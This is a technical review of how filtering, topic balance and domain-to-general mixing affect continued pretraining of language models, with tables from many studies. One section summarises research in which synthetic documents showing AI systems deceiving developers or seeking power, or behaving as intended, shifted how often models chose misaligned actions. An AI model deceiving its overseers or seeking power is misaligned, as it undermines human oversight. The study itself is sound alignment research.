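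| Training text | Average F1 on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 82.20 |
| Random passages | 82.58 |
| Passages above a noisy classifier cutoff | 82.88 |
| Domain corpora chosen by people | 83.46 |
| Passages the classifier scored highest | 83.65 |
| DSIR | 83.76 |

DSIR beat random selection by 1.2 points but beat taking the classifier's top-scoring passages by only 0.1. Matching the target's proportions was therefore not clearly better than picking the text most like the target.

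Filtering text for a poor proxy of the real use can be worse than not filtering at all. Models trained on text selected for a task in a different domain from the test task averaged 81.2, lower than models trained on random text or given no further training. Text selected for the other task in the same domain gave 82.9, barely above random text.

Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*. Their method, CRISP, sorts a web corpus of over 30 trillion tokens into clusters of similar passages, measures what share of the target sample falls in each cluster, and samples web text in the same proportions. The target sample only sets these proportions, so a few thousand exam questions can guide a training run of 120 billion tokens. The method assumes that web text and target text in the same cluster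 are interchangeable, which becomes less plausible as the clusters get larger.

In 1.3-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, CRISP beat a classifier filter on ARC-Easy (71.2 against 68.2) and MMLU (33.5 against 32.4). Nait Saada and colleagues later found that this advantage depends on the reference text. Importance sampling, the method CRISP uses, worked well when the reference was the test's own questions, but classifier filtering gave higher accuracy when the reference was a broad instruction dataset.

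Grangier and colleagues also tested switching data late in training, the experiment most relevant to continued pretraining. They trained a model on ordinary web text for about 91% of the run and on text matched to MMLU for the rest. It scored 32.9%, compared with 33.4% for matched text throughout and 30.1% for ordinary text throughout. Using matched text for only the last 9% of training therefore gave most of the benefit. All three models were weak, since random guessing would give about 25%.

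Their other experiments showed that matching has limits. A model trained on text matched to maths and programming problems scored 42.4% on ARC-Easy, compared with 58.4% for the model trained on ordinary text. Giving three tests equal weight in the mix produced a better average score across them than matching any one alone. When the researchers cut the pool to 120 billion tokens, the model trained on the matched text an average of 22 times, and matching stopped helping after about a quarter of the run.

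There is less evidence for making classes equal. In image-text training, *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes a moderate improvement from reducing the frequency gap between the most common and rarest keywords from about five orders of magnitude to less than two. The keywords were still far from equal. Equal counts also don't guarantee equal learning, because some classes are harder to learn. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) describes DoReMi, which adjusts the data mix to even out how far each domain's loss is above a reference level.

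### Direct tests in continued pretraining

Few studies have changed the balance of topics in continued pretraining while keeping the run length fixed. Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test, in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*. They sorted a 627-billion-token corpus into 12 topics and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens drawn at random. They then continued training it for another 30 billion tokens in separate runs, each raising one topic to roughly 30% of the mix.

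| Topic raised | Science and general knowledge | Common sense | Reading | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.11 | 46.95 | 32.61 | 47.48 |
| Science | 61.97 | 46.49 | 34.10 | 48.90 |
| Relationships | 58.87 | 48.10 | 33.11 | 48.36 |
| Health | 58.84 | 47.92 | 33.12 | 48.27 |
| Finance | 57.99 | 46.87 | 32.86 | 47.46 |
| Entertainment | 57.90 | 46.91 | 32.27 | 47.32 |

Extra science text helped most, and about nine-tenths of its net gain came from three tests made up mostly of science questions. Common-sense scores fell slightly. Eight of the 12 topics changed the average by less than 0.4 points, which is too little to support strong conclusions.

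The result fits the pattern that filters help most on tests resembling the text they select. It is weaker evidence about a typical project, because the starting model had seen only 30 billion tokens and may have had far more science left to learn than a modern base model would. The experiment also didn't test equal classes. In separate from-scratch runs, Peng and colleagues tried temperature sampling, a standard method that makes shares more even but not equal. Applied to topics, it raised the average by 1.18 points, compared with 1.57 for extra science and 1.74 for extra science, relationships and health together.

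### How much general text to keep

The balance that researchers have studied most in continued pretraining is between domain text and general text. Que and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, proposed a formula for it, which the survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) writes as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,w^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{w'}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on one kind of text, $w$ is that text's share of the mix, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. In the last term, $w'$ is $w$ plus a small constant, which keeps the term finite when $w$ is zero. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments, separately for domain and general text.

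The last term grows as the share shrinks, and it doesn't depend on $D$. If the formula is right, a longer run can't fully make up for a low share. The shape of the curve is an assumption, though it agrees with the thresholds Gu and colleagues found for memorising facts.

To choose a mix, a developer finds the domain share that gives the lowest predicted domain loss while keeping the rise in general loss within a cap. For example, if the general loss starts at 2.50 and the cap is 3%, the developer rejects any mix that raises it above 2.575. The cap is a judgement about how much forgetting is acceptable, so two developers with the same data can reasonably choose different mixes.

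*CMR Scaling Law* (2024) defines a critical mixture ratio, roughly the largest share of domain data that keeps general loss acceptable within the training budget. General loss tended to rise at first and then fall, so a short trial can make forgetting look worse than it will be at the end. For finance text, the critical share was 29.8% for a model with 460 million parameters and 34.9% for one with 940 million. For the smaller model, the share was higher for academic papers, at 36.7%, which were more familiar to the model because they made up more of the general text.

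General text can help with the domain as well. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) gives average scores after continued pretraining on synthetic domain text and replayed general text in different proportions:

| Domain to general text | Domain tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.411 | 0.575 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.426 | 0.576 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.441 | 0.582 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.428 | 0.581 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.414 | 0.574 |

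With nine parts domain text to one part general text, the model barely beat the baseline on the domain tests. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports a similar effect on loss, where including some general text in the second stage of training lowered the loss on the target text by as much as having 1.87 times the instruction data, 1.49 times the maths or 1.09 times the code. Code gained least, and the general corpus in those runs excluded code.

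These results don't support a single recommended ratio. The critical shares are near a third, the best mix in the synthetic-text study was half and half, and Guo and colleagues' medical recipe was 82% domain text. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) warns that a ratio chosen in one setting may no longer be best when the model size, the budget or the amount of repetition changes.

Newer formulas try to account for repeated data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) models training loss and the gap between training and test loss separately to predict when a small domain corpus will start to overfit at a given share of the training mix. In small from-scratch runs with several scarce sources, Sedova and colleagues found that choosing the number of passes separately for each source worked better than any mix that weighted the sources by size.

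### Categories and languages in instruction data

The most systematic study of class balance in already trained models uses instruction-response pairs instead of ordinary raw text. In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) continued pretraining four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on these pairs, computing the loss over both the instruction and the response. The pairs covered four categories (coding, maths, reasoning and general) and two languages (English and Japanese). Every run lasted 25,000 steps and was followed by the same fine-tuning.

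The table shows English scores out of 10 after fine-tuning, averaged over the four models. Each column varies its own category's share and splits the rest equally among the other three.

| Share of the category | Coding | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.25 | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| 25% | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.01 |
| 50% | 4.82 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| 100% | 4.97 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

Every category's score improved most when its share of the mix rose from zero to 25%. Raising the share from 50% to 100% changed the category's own score by 0.15 or less and lowered scores elsewhere. On the full English test, the four models averaged 4.97 with equal shares of each category and 4.42 with only coding data.

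Equal shares of each category were a good default but not the best mix. Models trained on a mix that was half reasoning data did better than models trained on equal shares in seven of eight comparisons, four of which were statistically significant. Reasoning data also gave the best overall scores of any single category, so what models learn from it probably helps in the other categories too.

The language results show that training only in the language of the test isn't always best. Training only on English lowered English reasoning scores for all four models compared with an even split of English and Japanese, and so did training only on Japanese. Kodama and Oda attribute the even split's advantage to transfer between the languages. The Japanese half may also have contributed different problems, in which case the advantage would come partly from the variety of problems rather than from the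 mix of languages.

The starting model also mattered. Three models with mostly English pretraining got worse at English as the Japanese share approached 100%, while a model pretrained on roughly equal amounts of the two languages did not. A base model that already performs well on a class seems to need less of it in the new mix.

### When 1% of the corpus is enough

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, got a large effect by changing about 1% of the training text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, including synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. In one version of the documents, the AI behaves as its developers would want, and in another it deceives them or seeks power. They tested the models by telling them they were AI assistants, describing such a choice and offering two actions. The table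 shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers generated thousands of documents for each question in the first column, so the drop from 45% to 9% could partly reflect the model learning the answers. The percentage for the held-out questions, for which they generated no documents, fell by almost as much.

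If shares of the training data act as priors, that may explain why 1% was enough. A prompt about an AI assistant doesn't specify what kind of AI it is, so the share that matters should be the share of aligned examples among texts about AI systems making such choices, which was probably far above 1%. This interpretation fits only part of the data, because the same quantity of misaligned examples raised the rate by only 6 points on the matched questions and not at all on the others.

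Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. The removal filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, but the rate was still 31%. Such a filter leaves the model with few examples of any kind in this area.

The researchers also tested continued pretraining by training the finished unfiltered model on 1 billion more tokens, half of them aligned examples and half replayed from earlier training. After identical post-training, this model took the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had aligned examples throughout. Continued pretraining thus did nearly as well with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, but they made up 50% of its data rather than 1% of the whole run.

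The late insertion lowered average accuracy on seven capability tests from 49% to 47%, and accuracy on MMLU from 53% to 47%. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers did not try intermediate amounts, so the comparison doesn't show how much less than half a billion tokens would have been enough.

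## How can the effect of size be separated from the effect of composition?

To separate the two effects, a developer needs at least the random-subset control described at the start, which is a run on a random sample of the pool the same size as the filtered set. Guo and colleagues included such a run in their medical experiments. The Portuguese experiment with LLaMA-2 7B did not, so we can only partly separate the two effects in its result.

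### Splitting the Portuguese result

The experiment produced three scores for each model size, and the differences between them divide the filtered corpus's lead into two parts.

| | 7B | 1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 20B training tokens | 32.88 | 13.01 |
| Unfiltered, 100B training tokens | 34.61 | 14.40 |
| Filtered, 20B training tokens | 37.57 | 13.70 |
| Gain from filtering at 20B | +4.69 | +0.69 |
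| Gain from 80B more unfiltered tokens | +1.73 | +1.39 |
| Filtered lead over 100B unfiltered | +2.96 | −0.70 |

The last row is the gain from filtering minus the gain from more text. It changes sign between the two models almost entirely because filtering helped the small model much less. The extra 80 billion tokens helped both models about equally, and the larger one slightly more. An unusually large benefit from more text therefore doesn't explain why the small model did better on the unfiltered corpus.

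The 4.69-point gain combines the effect of selection with that of a little repetition, because only the filtered model was trained on its text twice. Training a comparison model for two passes over a random 10 billion tokens would remove that difference. The 1.73-point gain combines the effects of more unique text and five times as much training. Separating those would take a run of five passes over the same 20 billion unfiltered tokens.

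The design also lacks an unfiltered corpus with the same topics as the filtered one. Without it, we can't tell whether the educational filter selected better pages or just more pages about school subjects. The design has no repeated runs with different random seeds either, which matters a great deal for the 0.70 points and less for the 4.69.

### Did the 20-billion-token run finish?

Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and scores often improve as it falls. A checkpoint taken 20 billion tokens into a 100-billion-token run may therefore score lower than the final model from a 20-billion-token run.

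Suppose the 20-billion-token unfiltered score came from such a checkpoint, and a run planned for that length would have scored $d$ points higher. At 7 billion parameters, the gain from filtering would then be $4.69 - d$ and the gain from more text $1.73 - d$. The difference between these gains, which is the filtered model's final lead, would still be 2.96. If $d$ were 1.73, the last 80 billion tokens would have added nothing. At 1.1 billion parameters, a $d$ of only 0.69 would reduce the gain from filtering to zero.

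The public record doesn't settle whether the 20-billion-token model was a checkpoint or a separately trained model, but a checkpoint seems more likely. The researchers' page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ClassiCC-Corpus' *Curio 7B*, lists one unfiltered 7B model and no separate 20-billion-token version. For the smaller model, ClassiCC-Corpus' *Curio 1.1B* lists versions at 50 and 100 billion tokens with "intermediate" in their names. The missing 20-billion-token version is weak evidence, though, because researchers don't release every model they train.

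There is a similar doubt about the 100-billion-token score of the small model. Almeida and colleagues describe that model as having made one full pass over about 120 billion tokens, and *Tucano 2 Cool* puts its training at about 150 billion. Either figure would make the 100-billion-token score a mid-run one too. (*Tucano 2 Cool* gives 150 billion for the 7B model as well, which conflicts with the 100 billion that its developers report.)

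### High-scoring pages against low-scoring pages

The same team ran the closest experiment to the missing control. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) continued pretraining the same two base models on two 10-billion-token sets from the same Portuguese corpus. One set held pages that passed the earlier educational filter (a score above 2.5), and the other held pages that scored between 0.5 and 2.0. The models trained on each set repeatedly, for the same total number of tokens, so the comparison holds unique tokens, training tokens and passes constant.

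The researchers also had a 7-billion-parameter language model rewrite every page in four styles, such as an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. They added these rewrites to the originals in two further conditions. The table shows each model's best score at any point in training.

| Training text | 7B | 1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring pages | 38.5 | 13.7 |
| Low-scoring pages | 35.2 | 15.1 |
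| High-scoring pages and rewrites | 41.0 | 15.1 |
| Low-scoring pages and rewrites | 35.8 | 13.8 |

With size held equal, training on the high-scoring pages raised the larger model's score by 3.3 points and lowered the smaller model's by 1.4. Having less text therefore doesn't fully explain the small model's poor results with filtered data. The educational pages themselves seem to have suited it less, though the gap could be noise, since these are single runs and the small model's curves crossed several times.

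Low-scoring pages are not a random sample, which would have included some high-scoring pages (about a tenth of the corpus, by Almeida and colleagues' count) and some that scored below 0.5. The high-scoring pages would probably raise the model's score and those below 0.5 might lower it, so it's hard to say whether the 3.3 points overstate or understate the filter's gain over random selection.

Almeida and colleagues note that the rewritten conditions had about four times as many unique tokens. They argue that this can't be the main reason for the gain, since the same increase helped the low-scoring set much less. But that argument assumes that extra text is worth the same whatever its quality. Four versions of a useful page contain more useful text than four versions of a useless one, so the increase would help the high-scoring set more even if rewriting did nothing but add variety.

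They also describe the interaction between rewriting and quality as weaker in the small model, but the peak scores don't clearly support this. Rewriting added 1.9 points more to the high-scoring set than to the low-scoring set at 7 billion parameters, and 2.7 points more at 1.1 billion. Each of these figures is a difference between two differences, so it includes noise from all four runs.

### A full set of runs

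A proper design varies size independently of filtering and of class balance, and includes runs that distinguish adding noise from replacing useful text with noise. The table below applies this design to the opening example, in which a pool of 10 billion tokens is 10% useful and a filter keeps 1.2 billion tokens that are 75% useful. Every run processes 2.4 billion training tokens.

| Corpus | How to build it | Unique tokens | Different useful tokens | Passes |
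|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Everything | 10B | 1B | 0.24 |
| Random | Random pages from the pool | 1.2B | 0.12B | 2 |
| Half random | A random half of Random | 0.6B | 0.06B | 4 |
| Filtered | Pages the filter keeps | 1.2B | 0.9B | 2 |
| Half filtered | A random half of Filtered | 0.6B | 0.45B | 4 |
| Topic-matched | Random pages in Filtered's topic proportions | 1.2B | Depends on the filter | 2 |
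| Half topic-matched | A random half of Topic-matched | 0.6B | Depends on the filter | 4 |
| Filtered within topics | The best 12% of each topic | 1.2B | Depends on the filter | 2 |
| Mixed | Half filtered plus 0.6B of discarded text | 1.2B | 0.46B | 2 |

Each half-size corpus is a subset of a larger one. Otherwise, the larger corpus might do better because it happened to contain better pages rather than because it was larger. The halves should also keep the topic proportions of the corpora they come from, or cutting the size would also change the composition.

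Each useful comparison changes one thing:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Filtered and Random | Everything the filter selects for, at equal size |
| Random and Pool | Size, for ordinary text |
| Random and Half random | Size again, when both corpora are small |
| Filtered and Half filtered | Size, for selected text |
| Topic-matched and Random | The change in topics |
| Filtered and Topic-matched | The choice of pages within topics |
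| Topic-matched and Half topic-matched | Size, with the new topic mix |
| Mixed and Half filtered | Adding discarded text to the same useful text |
| Mixed and Filtered | Replacing half of the filtered text with discarded text |
| Filtered and Pool | Which corpus to use, but not why |

The last comparison is the one most studies report. The others break it down:

$$\text{Filtered} - \text{Pool} = (\text{Filtered} - \text{Topic-matched}) + (\text{Topic-matched} - \text{Random}) + (\text{Random} - \text{Pool})$$

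The three terms are the choice of pages, the change in topics and the loss of size. They always add up to the total difference, but the split isn't unique. We could also measure the effect of topics by comparing "Filtered" with "Filtered within topics", and the two answers may differ, for example if the filter is better at selecting good science pages than good sports pages. If they differ a lot, a developer should report both.

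Crossing the factors shows whether the effect of one depends on another. If size matters less for selected text than for ordinary text, halving the filtered set will reduce performance less than halving the random one. Halving the topic-matched corpus might reduce performance more than halving the random one if the new mix relies heavily on a scarce topic. To test an equal mix of classes instead of the filter's topic mix, the developer would give each class an equal share of the topic-matched corpora.

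The full design takes 27 runs, with three seeds for each of the nine corpora, and uses about 65 billion training tokens, well below the 100 billion of the single unfiltered Portuguese run. A crossover may appear only in longer training, so Pool, Random and Filtered are worth repeating at 20 billion tokens per run, which would add 180 billion tokens with three seeds. If the budget is too small for that, the random subset is the last control to drop.

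A size control is unnecessary if training ends before the model finishes one pass over the smaller corpus. Neither model then repeats any data, and a random subset of the pool would give the same kind of training data as the whole pool, so any difference between the models comes from composition.

### Why everything can't be matched at once

A filtered and an unfiltered corpus cannot be compared with training tokens, unique tokens and useful tokens all held equal. If a corpus has $U$ unique tokens and a share $s$ of them is useful, it has $sU$ unique useful tokens. In a run of $T$ training tokens, the model sees $sT$ useful tokens, counting repeats. Two corpora with equal $U$ and equal $sU$ must also have equal $s$, which removes the difference the experiment was meant to test.

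The developer has to choose what to hold fixed. These are the options for the worked example:

| Held equal | Filtered text | Random text | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens and unique tokens | 1.2B, 2 passes | 1.2B, 2 passes | 7.5 times as much useful text in the filtered set |
| Training tokens and different useful tokens | 0.16B, 15 passes | 1.2B, 2 passes | Repetition, and 7.5 times as many useful exposures |
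| Different useful tokens and exposures to them | 0.16B, 2 passes | 1.2B, 2 passes | The random run is 7.5 times as long |

Keeping training tokens and unique tokens equal suits a developer choosing a filter. Keeping the amount of useful text and the number of exposures to it equal suits a researcher asking whether noise does harm beyond taking up training time. Allen-Zhu and Li used this second design in their experiment with junk biographies. It requires training on the noisy text for much longer, which may cause more forgetting in a model that was already pretrained. The middle option is rarely a good idea, because 15 passes over a small corpus introduce a separate problem.

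### Targeted and random removal in supervised training

The value of a random control is easiest to see in a supervised study, in which models learned from labelled examples instead of raw text. In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained Russian model on three classification tasks after removing examples with suspicious labels. For each filtered set, they also trained on a set with the same number of examples removed at random.

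The experiment used two filters. Confident Learning trains models on part of the data and flags examples in the rest whose labels conflict with those models' confident predictions. Dataset Cartography tracks a model's predictions over ten epochs and flags examples whose given label never receives a high probability. The table splits the change in F1, in points, into the loss from removing that many examples and the gain from choosing which ones to remove.

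| Task and filter | Removed | Cost of random removal | Benefit of selection | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, Confident Learning | 3.75% | −0.28 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Emotion, Dataset Cartography | 9.28% | −1.16 | +0.23 | −0.93 |
| Acceptability, Confident Learning | 18.38% | −5.39 | +1.66 | −3.73 |
| Acceptability, Dataset Cartography | 14.48% | −3.38 | +1.41 | −1.97 |
| Entailment, Confident Learning | 35.47% | −12.14 | +13.48 | +1.34 |
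| Entailment, Dataset Cartography | 10.95% | −5.93 | +5.90 | −0.03 |

Comparison with the random controls shows that in five of six cases the filter chose examples that were less valuable than average. Removing them still usually did more harm than good, so five of the six filters look useless or harmful when judged by the net change alone. A developer who sees this pattern should correct or down-weight the suspicious examples rather than conclude that the filter can't find them.

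Shevchenko and Bruches write that targeted removal beat random removal on all three corpora, but Confident Learning on the emotion data is a small exception. Every figure comes from one seed. The entailment results are especially uncertain because the test set had only about 290 examples, so the one net improvement amounts to roughly four more correct answers. The loss of almost 6 points after randomly dropping 11% of the data also looks more like an unlucky run than a real effect of having less data.

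Random removal did not control for class balance either. On the acceptability task, in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical and sensible, the smaller "unacceptable" class made up 82% of the examples removed by Confident Learning and 94% of those removed by Dataset Cartography. Random removal would have left the class proportions roughly unchanged. The selection benefit in the table therefore includes any harm from depleting the smaller class, which counts as much as the larger one in the F1 score used here. Removing random examples from each class in the filter's proportions would isolate the effect of which examples the filter selects within each class.

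All the models trained for three epochs, so those with fewer examples also got fewer updates. Part of the performance drop attributed to random removal therefore comes from shorter training.

### Nested subsets and wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026) handle several of these problems better in another supervised study, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned a model to read a message, such as a customer's complaint, and pick one of several options. A language model wrote and labelled the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test examples.

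Their subsets ranged from 5% to 100% of the examples, and each subset contained all the smaller ones. For each subset, they kept the same fraction of examples, and always at least one, from every combination of category and correct answer. The class balance therefore stayed almost fixed as the size changed.

| Examples | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.4% |
| 143 | 1 | 74.3% |
| 281 | 1 | 74.6% |
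| 564 | 2 | 79.8% |
| 987 | 1 | 82.7% |
| 1,413 | 2 | 84.8% |
| 2,108 | 1 | 87.0% |
| 2,818 | 4 | 86.9% |

A small subset gets fewer updates when the number of epochs is fixed, so Khan and Misri retrained two of the subsets for about as many updates as the full set received. With 143 examples, this took 54 epochs and raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.2%. With 564, it took 20 epochs and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 80.6%. Those gains close 15% and 23% of the gap to the full set. The rest of the gap is more plausibly due to having fewer different examples, but the test can't prove this because the extra updates all came from repeated examples. Even the gains are uncertain, because a second ordinary run with 564 examples reached 80.9% without extra training.

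They then replaced some of the correct labels with wrong ones. In one version, the wrong label was chosen at random from the other options. In another, it was always the option that well-trained models most often confused with the right one. The table shows runs with the same seed.

| Examples | All labels correct | 20% random errors | 20% confusable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,413 | 85.4% | 79.7% | – |
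| 2,818 | 86.9% | 83.5% | 79.4% |

A correctly labeled half of the examples did better than the full set with a fifth of its labels wrong. Doubling the number of examples still helped, adding 3.8 points when the labels were noisy and 1.5 when they were clean. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with random errors was worth about 1,098 clean examples, so each example in it was worth about 0.39 of a clean one. The formula for random errors in yes-or-no labels gives a similar value, 0.36, at this noise rate, but the agreement may be luck because many of these questions had more than two options. With confusable errors, each example was worth only 0.16 of a clean one.

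A perfect filter would have removed the 548 wrong examples and left 2,270 correct ones. Since 2,108 correct examples were enough for 87.0%, such a filter would probably have recovered all the lost accuracy. Most of the Russian filters did much worse than this because real filters also discard good examples.

The gap between the two kinds of error may be somewhat too large, because the researchers used the test examples to find out which options models confuse. The nesting, the equal-update runs and the crossing of size with noise transfer to continued pretraining, but the rest does not transfer directly, because nobody labels the text there and one document can teach many things at once.

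### Adding text in continued pretraining

Two experiments in the Portuguese work on the 1.1-billion-parameter model show what happens without such controls. In one, Almeida and colleagues filtered about 120 billion tokens with simple rules and kept 78 billion. Continued pretraining on the filtered text gave better scores than on the unfiltered text for about 80 billion training tokens, but then the filtered model's scores declined.

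Up to that point neither model had repeated any text, so the early lead came from composition. The researchers connect the decline with the end of the first pass. That link would be surprising, because the evidence on repetition suggests that a second pass over a corpus this large is worth almost as much as fresh text. Training a model on 78 billion randomly chosen tokens would test the explanation. Repetition would be the likely cause if that model declined at the same point; otherwise, the likely cause would be the filter or chance.

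In the other experiment, they added roughly 20 billion tokens of educational and scientific pages to 80 billion tokens from ClueWeb, the commercially crawled corpus, and trained for two passes. The model with the added pages led for the first 60 billion tokens, fell behind between 60 and 150 billion, and then pulled ahead by as much as 1.5 points. A study that stopped at 100 billion tokens would have reported a different winner from one that stopped at 50 or 160 billion.

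Two passes over the larger mixture also take about 40 billion more training tokens than two passes over ClueWeb alone, so the final scores compare runs with different amounts of training. Testing whether the educational pages helped more than the same amount of ordinary text would require a run that adds 20 billion ordinary tokens instead.

### Schedules, tuning and seeds

Each run in a comparison should have its own complete learning-rate schedule, planned for its own length, because the schedule can change the result. *ptt5-v2* reports that when pretraining was continued on a mid-sized Portuguese T5 model, a gradually falling rate worked better for up to two passes, a constant rate worked better after that, and the two were level by the end. Training a separate run for every length takes a lot of compute. Training once at a constant rate and branching off a short run with a falling rate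 at each point of interest takes less.

A study must also either tune the training settings separately for each corpus or use the same settings for all. Using the same settings makes the comparison simple but may favour one corpus. For example, stronger weight decay helped Fang and colleagues' from-scratch models with repeated text but not with fresh text, so a study that used one weight decay for both could make repetition look much worse than it has to be. Khan and Misri kept the learning rate fixed as their data shrank, and they acknowledge that the best value surely changes.

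The Portuguese experiments give a rough idea of how much training settings can affect scores. Two sets of runs used the same educational filter, the same 7-billion-parameter base model and about 20 billion training tokens, but different optimisers and learning rates. One scored 37.57 and the other 38.5. Some of that difference probably comes from chance and from picking the best checkpoint, but it is over half the size of the 1.73-point gain from 80 billion extra tokens. A developer who tunes these settings should give each corpus the same number of trials and keep the tuning questions out of the final test.

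Chance is the hardest part to deal with on a small budget. If repeated runs on one corpus have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. For a difference to be at least twice as large as that, $\sigma$ must be small enough:

| Portuguese result | Difference | Largest $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, gain from filtering at 20B | 4.69 | 1.66 |
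| 7B, filtered lead over 100B | 2.96 | 1.05 |
| 1.1B, filtered deficit | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Nobody has published $\sigma$ for these runs. A value below 1 seems reasonable for an average of more than 40 tasks, and would make the 7B result fairly secure. A value below 0.25 is much less likely, so the 1.1B deficit is best treated as a tie. An interaction calculated from four single runs has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$, so claims that filtering works better at one model size than another need the most repeated runs.

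Khan and Misri found that results varied more between seeds when there was less data. The standard deviation was 1.6 points with 564 examples, 0.7 with 1,413 and 0.1 with the full set, although the first two figures come from only two runs each. A study that repeats only its largest run will therefore underestimate the variation between seeds in its smaller runs. When the corpus is a random subset, each run with a new seed should also use a new subset, since some subsets happen to give better results than others.

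Comparing models question by question also helps, because it removes variation due to question difficulty. The four models trained on the full set had nearly identical accuracy, but pairs of them gave different answers to 9.5% of the questions on average. So if a filtered model disagrees with the unfiltered one on about a tenth of the questions, filtering may not have changed what the model learned.

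### Filters that resemble the benchmark

A well-controlled experiment can still mislead if the benchmark favours the kind of text that the filter selects. In the rewriting experiment at 7 billion parameters, training on high-scoring pages with rewrites gave exam results almost 13 points higher than training on low-scoring pages with rewrites. On social media tasks, training on the low-scoring pages without rewrites gave the best result of the four conditions, 46.3. The filter's average advantage therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of exams and social media tasks.

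A developer should include some tests on the kinds of text that the filter removes, as Malaquias Junior and colleagues did when they gave legal and medical models a general exam. An educational filter may also raise the share of pages that reproduce old exam papers, so it's worth searching both corpora for the test questions.

### When more data seems to stop helping

Different measures also level off at different points in the same run. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining eight instruction-tuned Qwen models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They saved 18 checkpoints of each model and averaged the trained weights with the original ones to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

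They tested every checkpoint with multiple-choice medical questions and with 216 open-ended medical prompts. For the open-ended prompts, another language model judged whether it preferred the checkpoint's answer or the original model's. To measure when each score levelled off, they fitted the curve

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A - y_0)\left(1 - e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

where $x$ is the number of training tokens, $y_0$ the starting score, $A$ the level the score approaches and $\tau$ the speed. The model reaches 90% of its total gain at $x = \tau \ln 10$. The median was 1.7 billion tokens for preference and 3.5 billion for exam accuracy.

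With a $\tau$ that matches the exam figure, a model would have only about two-thirds of its eventual exam gain after 1.7 billion tokens. A developer who looked only at preference scores would conclude that the remaining text was useless and might choose a 2-billion-token corpus over a larger one. The models apparently learned medical style before they finished learning medical facts, which may explain why preference scores levelled off early. In the judge's ratings of separate qualities, helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factual accuracy kept rising, most visibly in the Qwen2.5 models. The shift in which words the models used, which was measured without a judge, reached 90% after 1.9 billion tokens.

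The size of the lag is uncertain. Doll and colleagues could fit both curves well for only six models, and preference levelled off first in five of them. The median lag was 1.5 billion tokens, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.9 billion and a p-value of 0.06.

Each model's checkpoints also come from a single run with a falling learning rate, the same problem as in the Portuguese experiment, but it matters less here because both measures used the same checkpoints. If the rate fell to zero over the full run, it would still have been at about 98% of its peak after 1.7 billion tokens and 80% after 3.5 billion, so the falling rate probably didn't cause the early plateau. This doesn't make 3.5 billion tokens a recommended corpus size, since a run planned for that length would have followed a different schedule.

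## Can small trial runs predict how strictly to filter?

Small trials can rule out poor filters, but they often lead to the wrong choice of how strictly to filter, partly because a short run repeats the filtered text less than the full run will. Researchers have proposed trials that repeat the text as often as the full run will, and formulas that predict the loss from text quality. Nearly all the tests used models trained from scratch. The one formula developed for continued pretraining has no term for repetition.

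A developer usually has to choose the filter before the full run, but the ranking of filters can change with scale. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, for example, a trial with the smallest models would have favoured a filter, but the largest models did best without one.

### How often a small run picks the better corpus

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on each of 25 corpora, including versions made with the same quality filters at different cutoffs. For about 80% of pairs of corpora, the 150-million-parameter models gave the same ranking as the 1-billion-parameter models. Eight methods that extrapolated from several small sizes did no better for the same compute.

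The 80% figure is less reassuring when the aim is to pick a single corpus. Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs. A trial that wrongly ranked the worst corpus first but ordered the others correctly would get only 24 pairs wrong, so it would be 92% accurate. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates how much a choice can lose at a given level of agreement, and often it can lose the maximum possible. These are worst cases, not forecasts, but neighbouring cutoffs of one filter are probably among the harder pairs to rank, so 80% may be too high for them.

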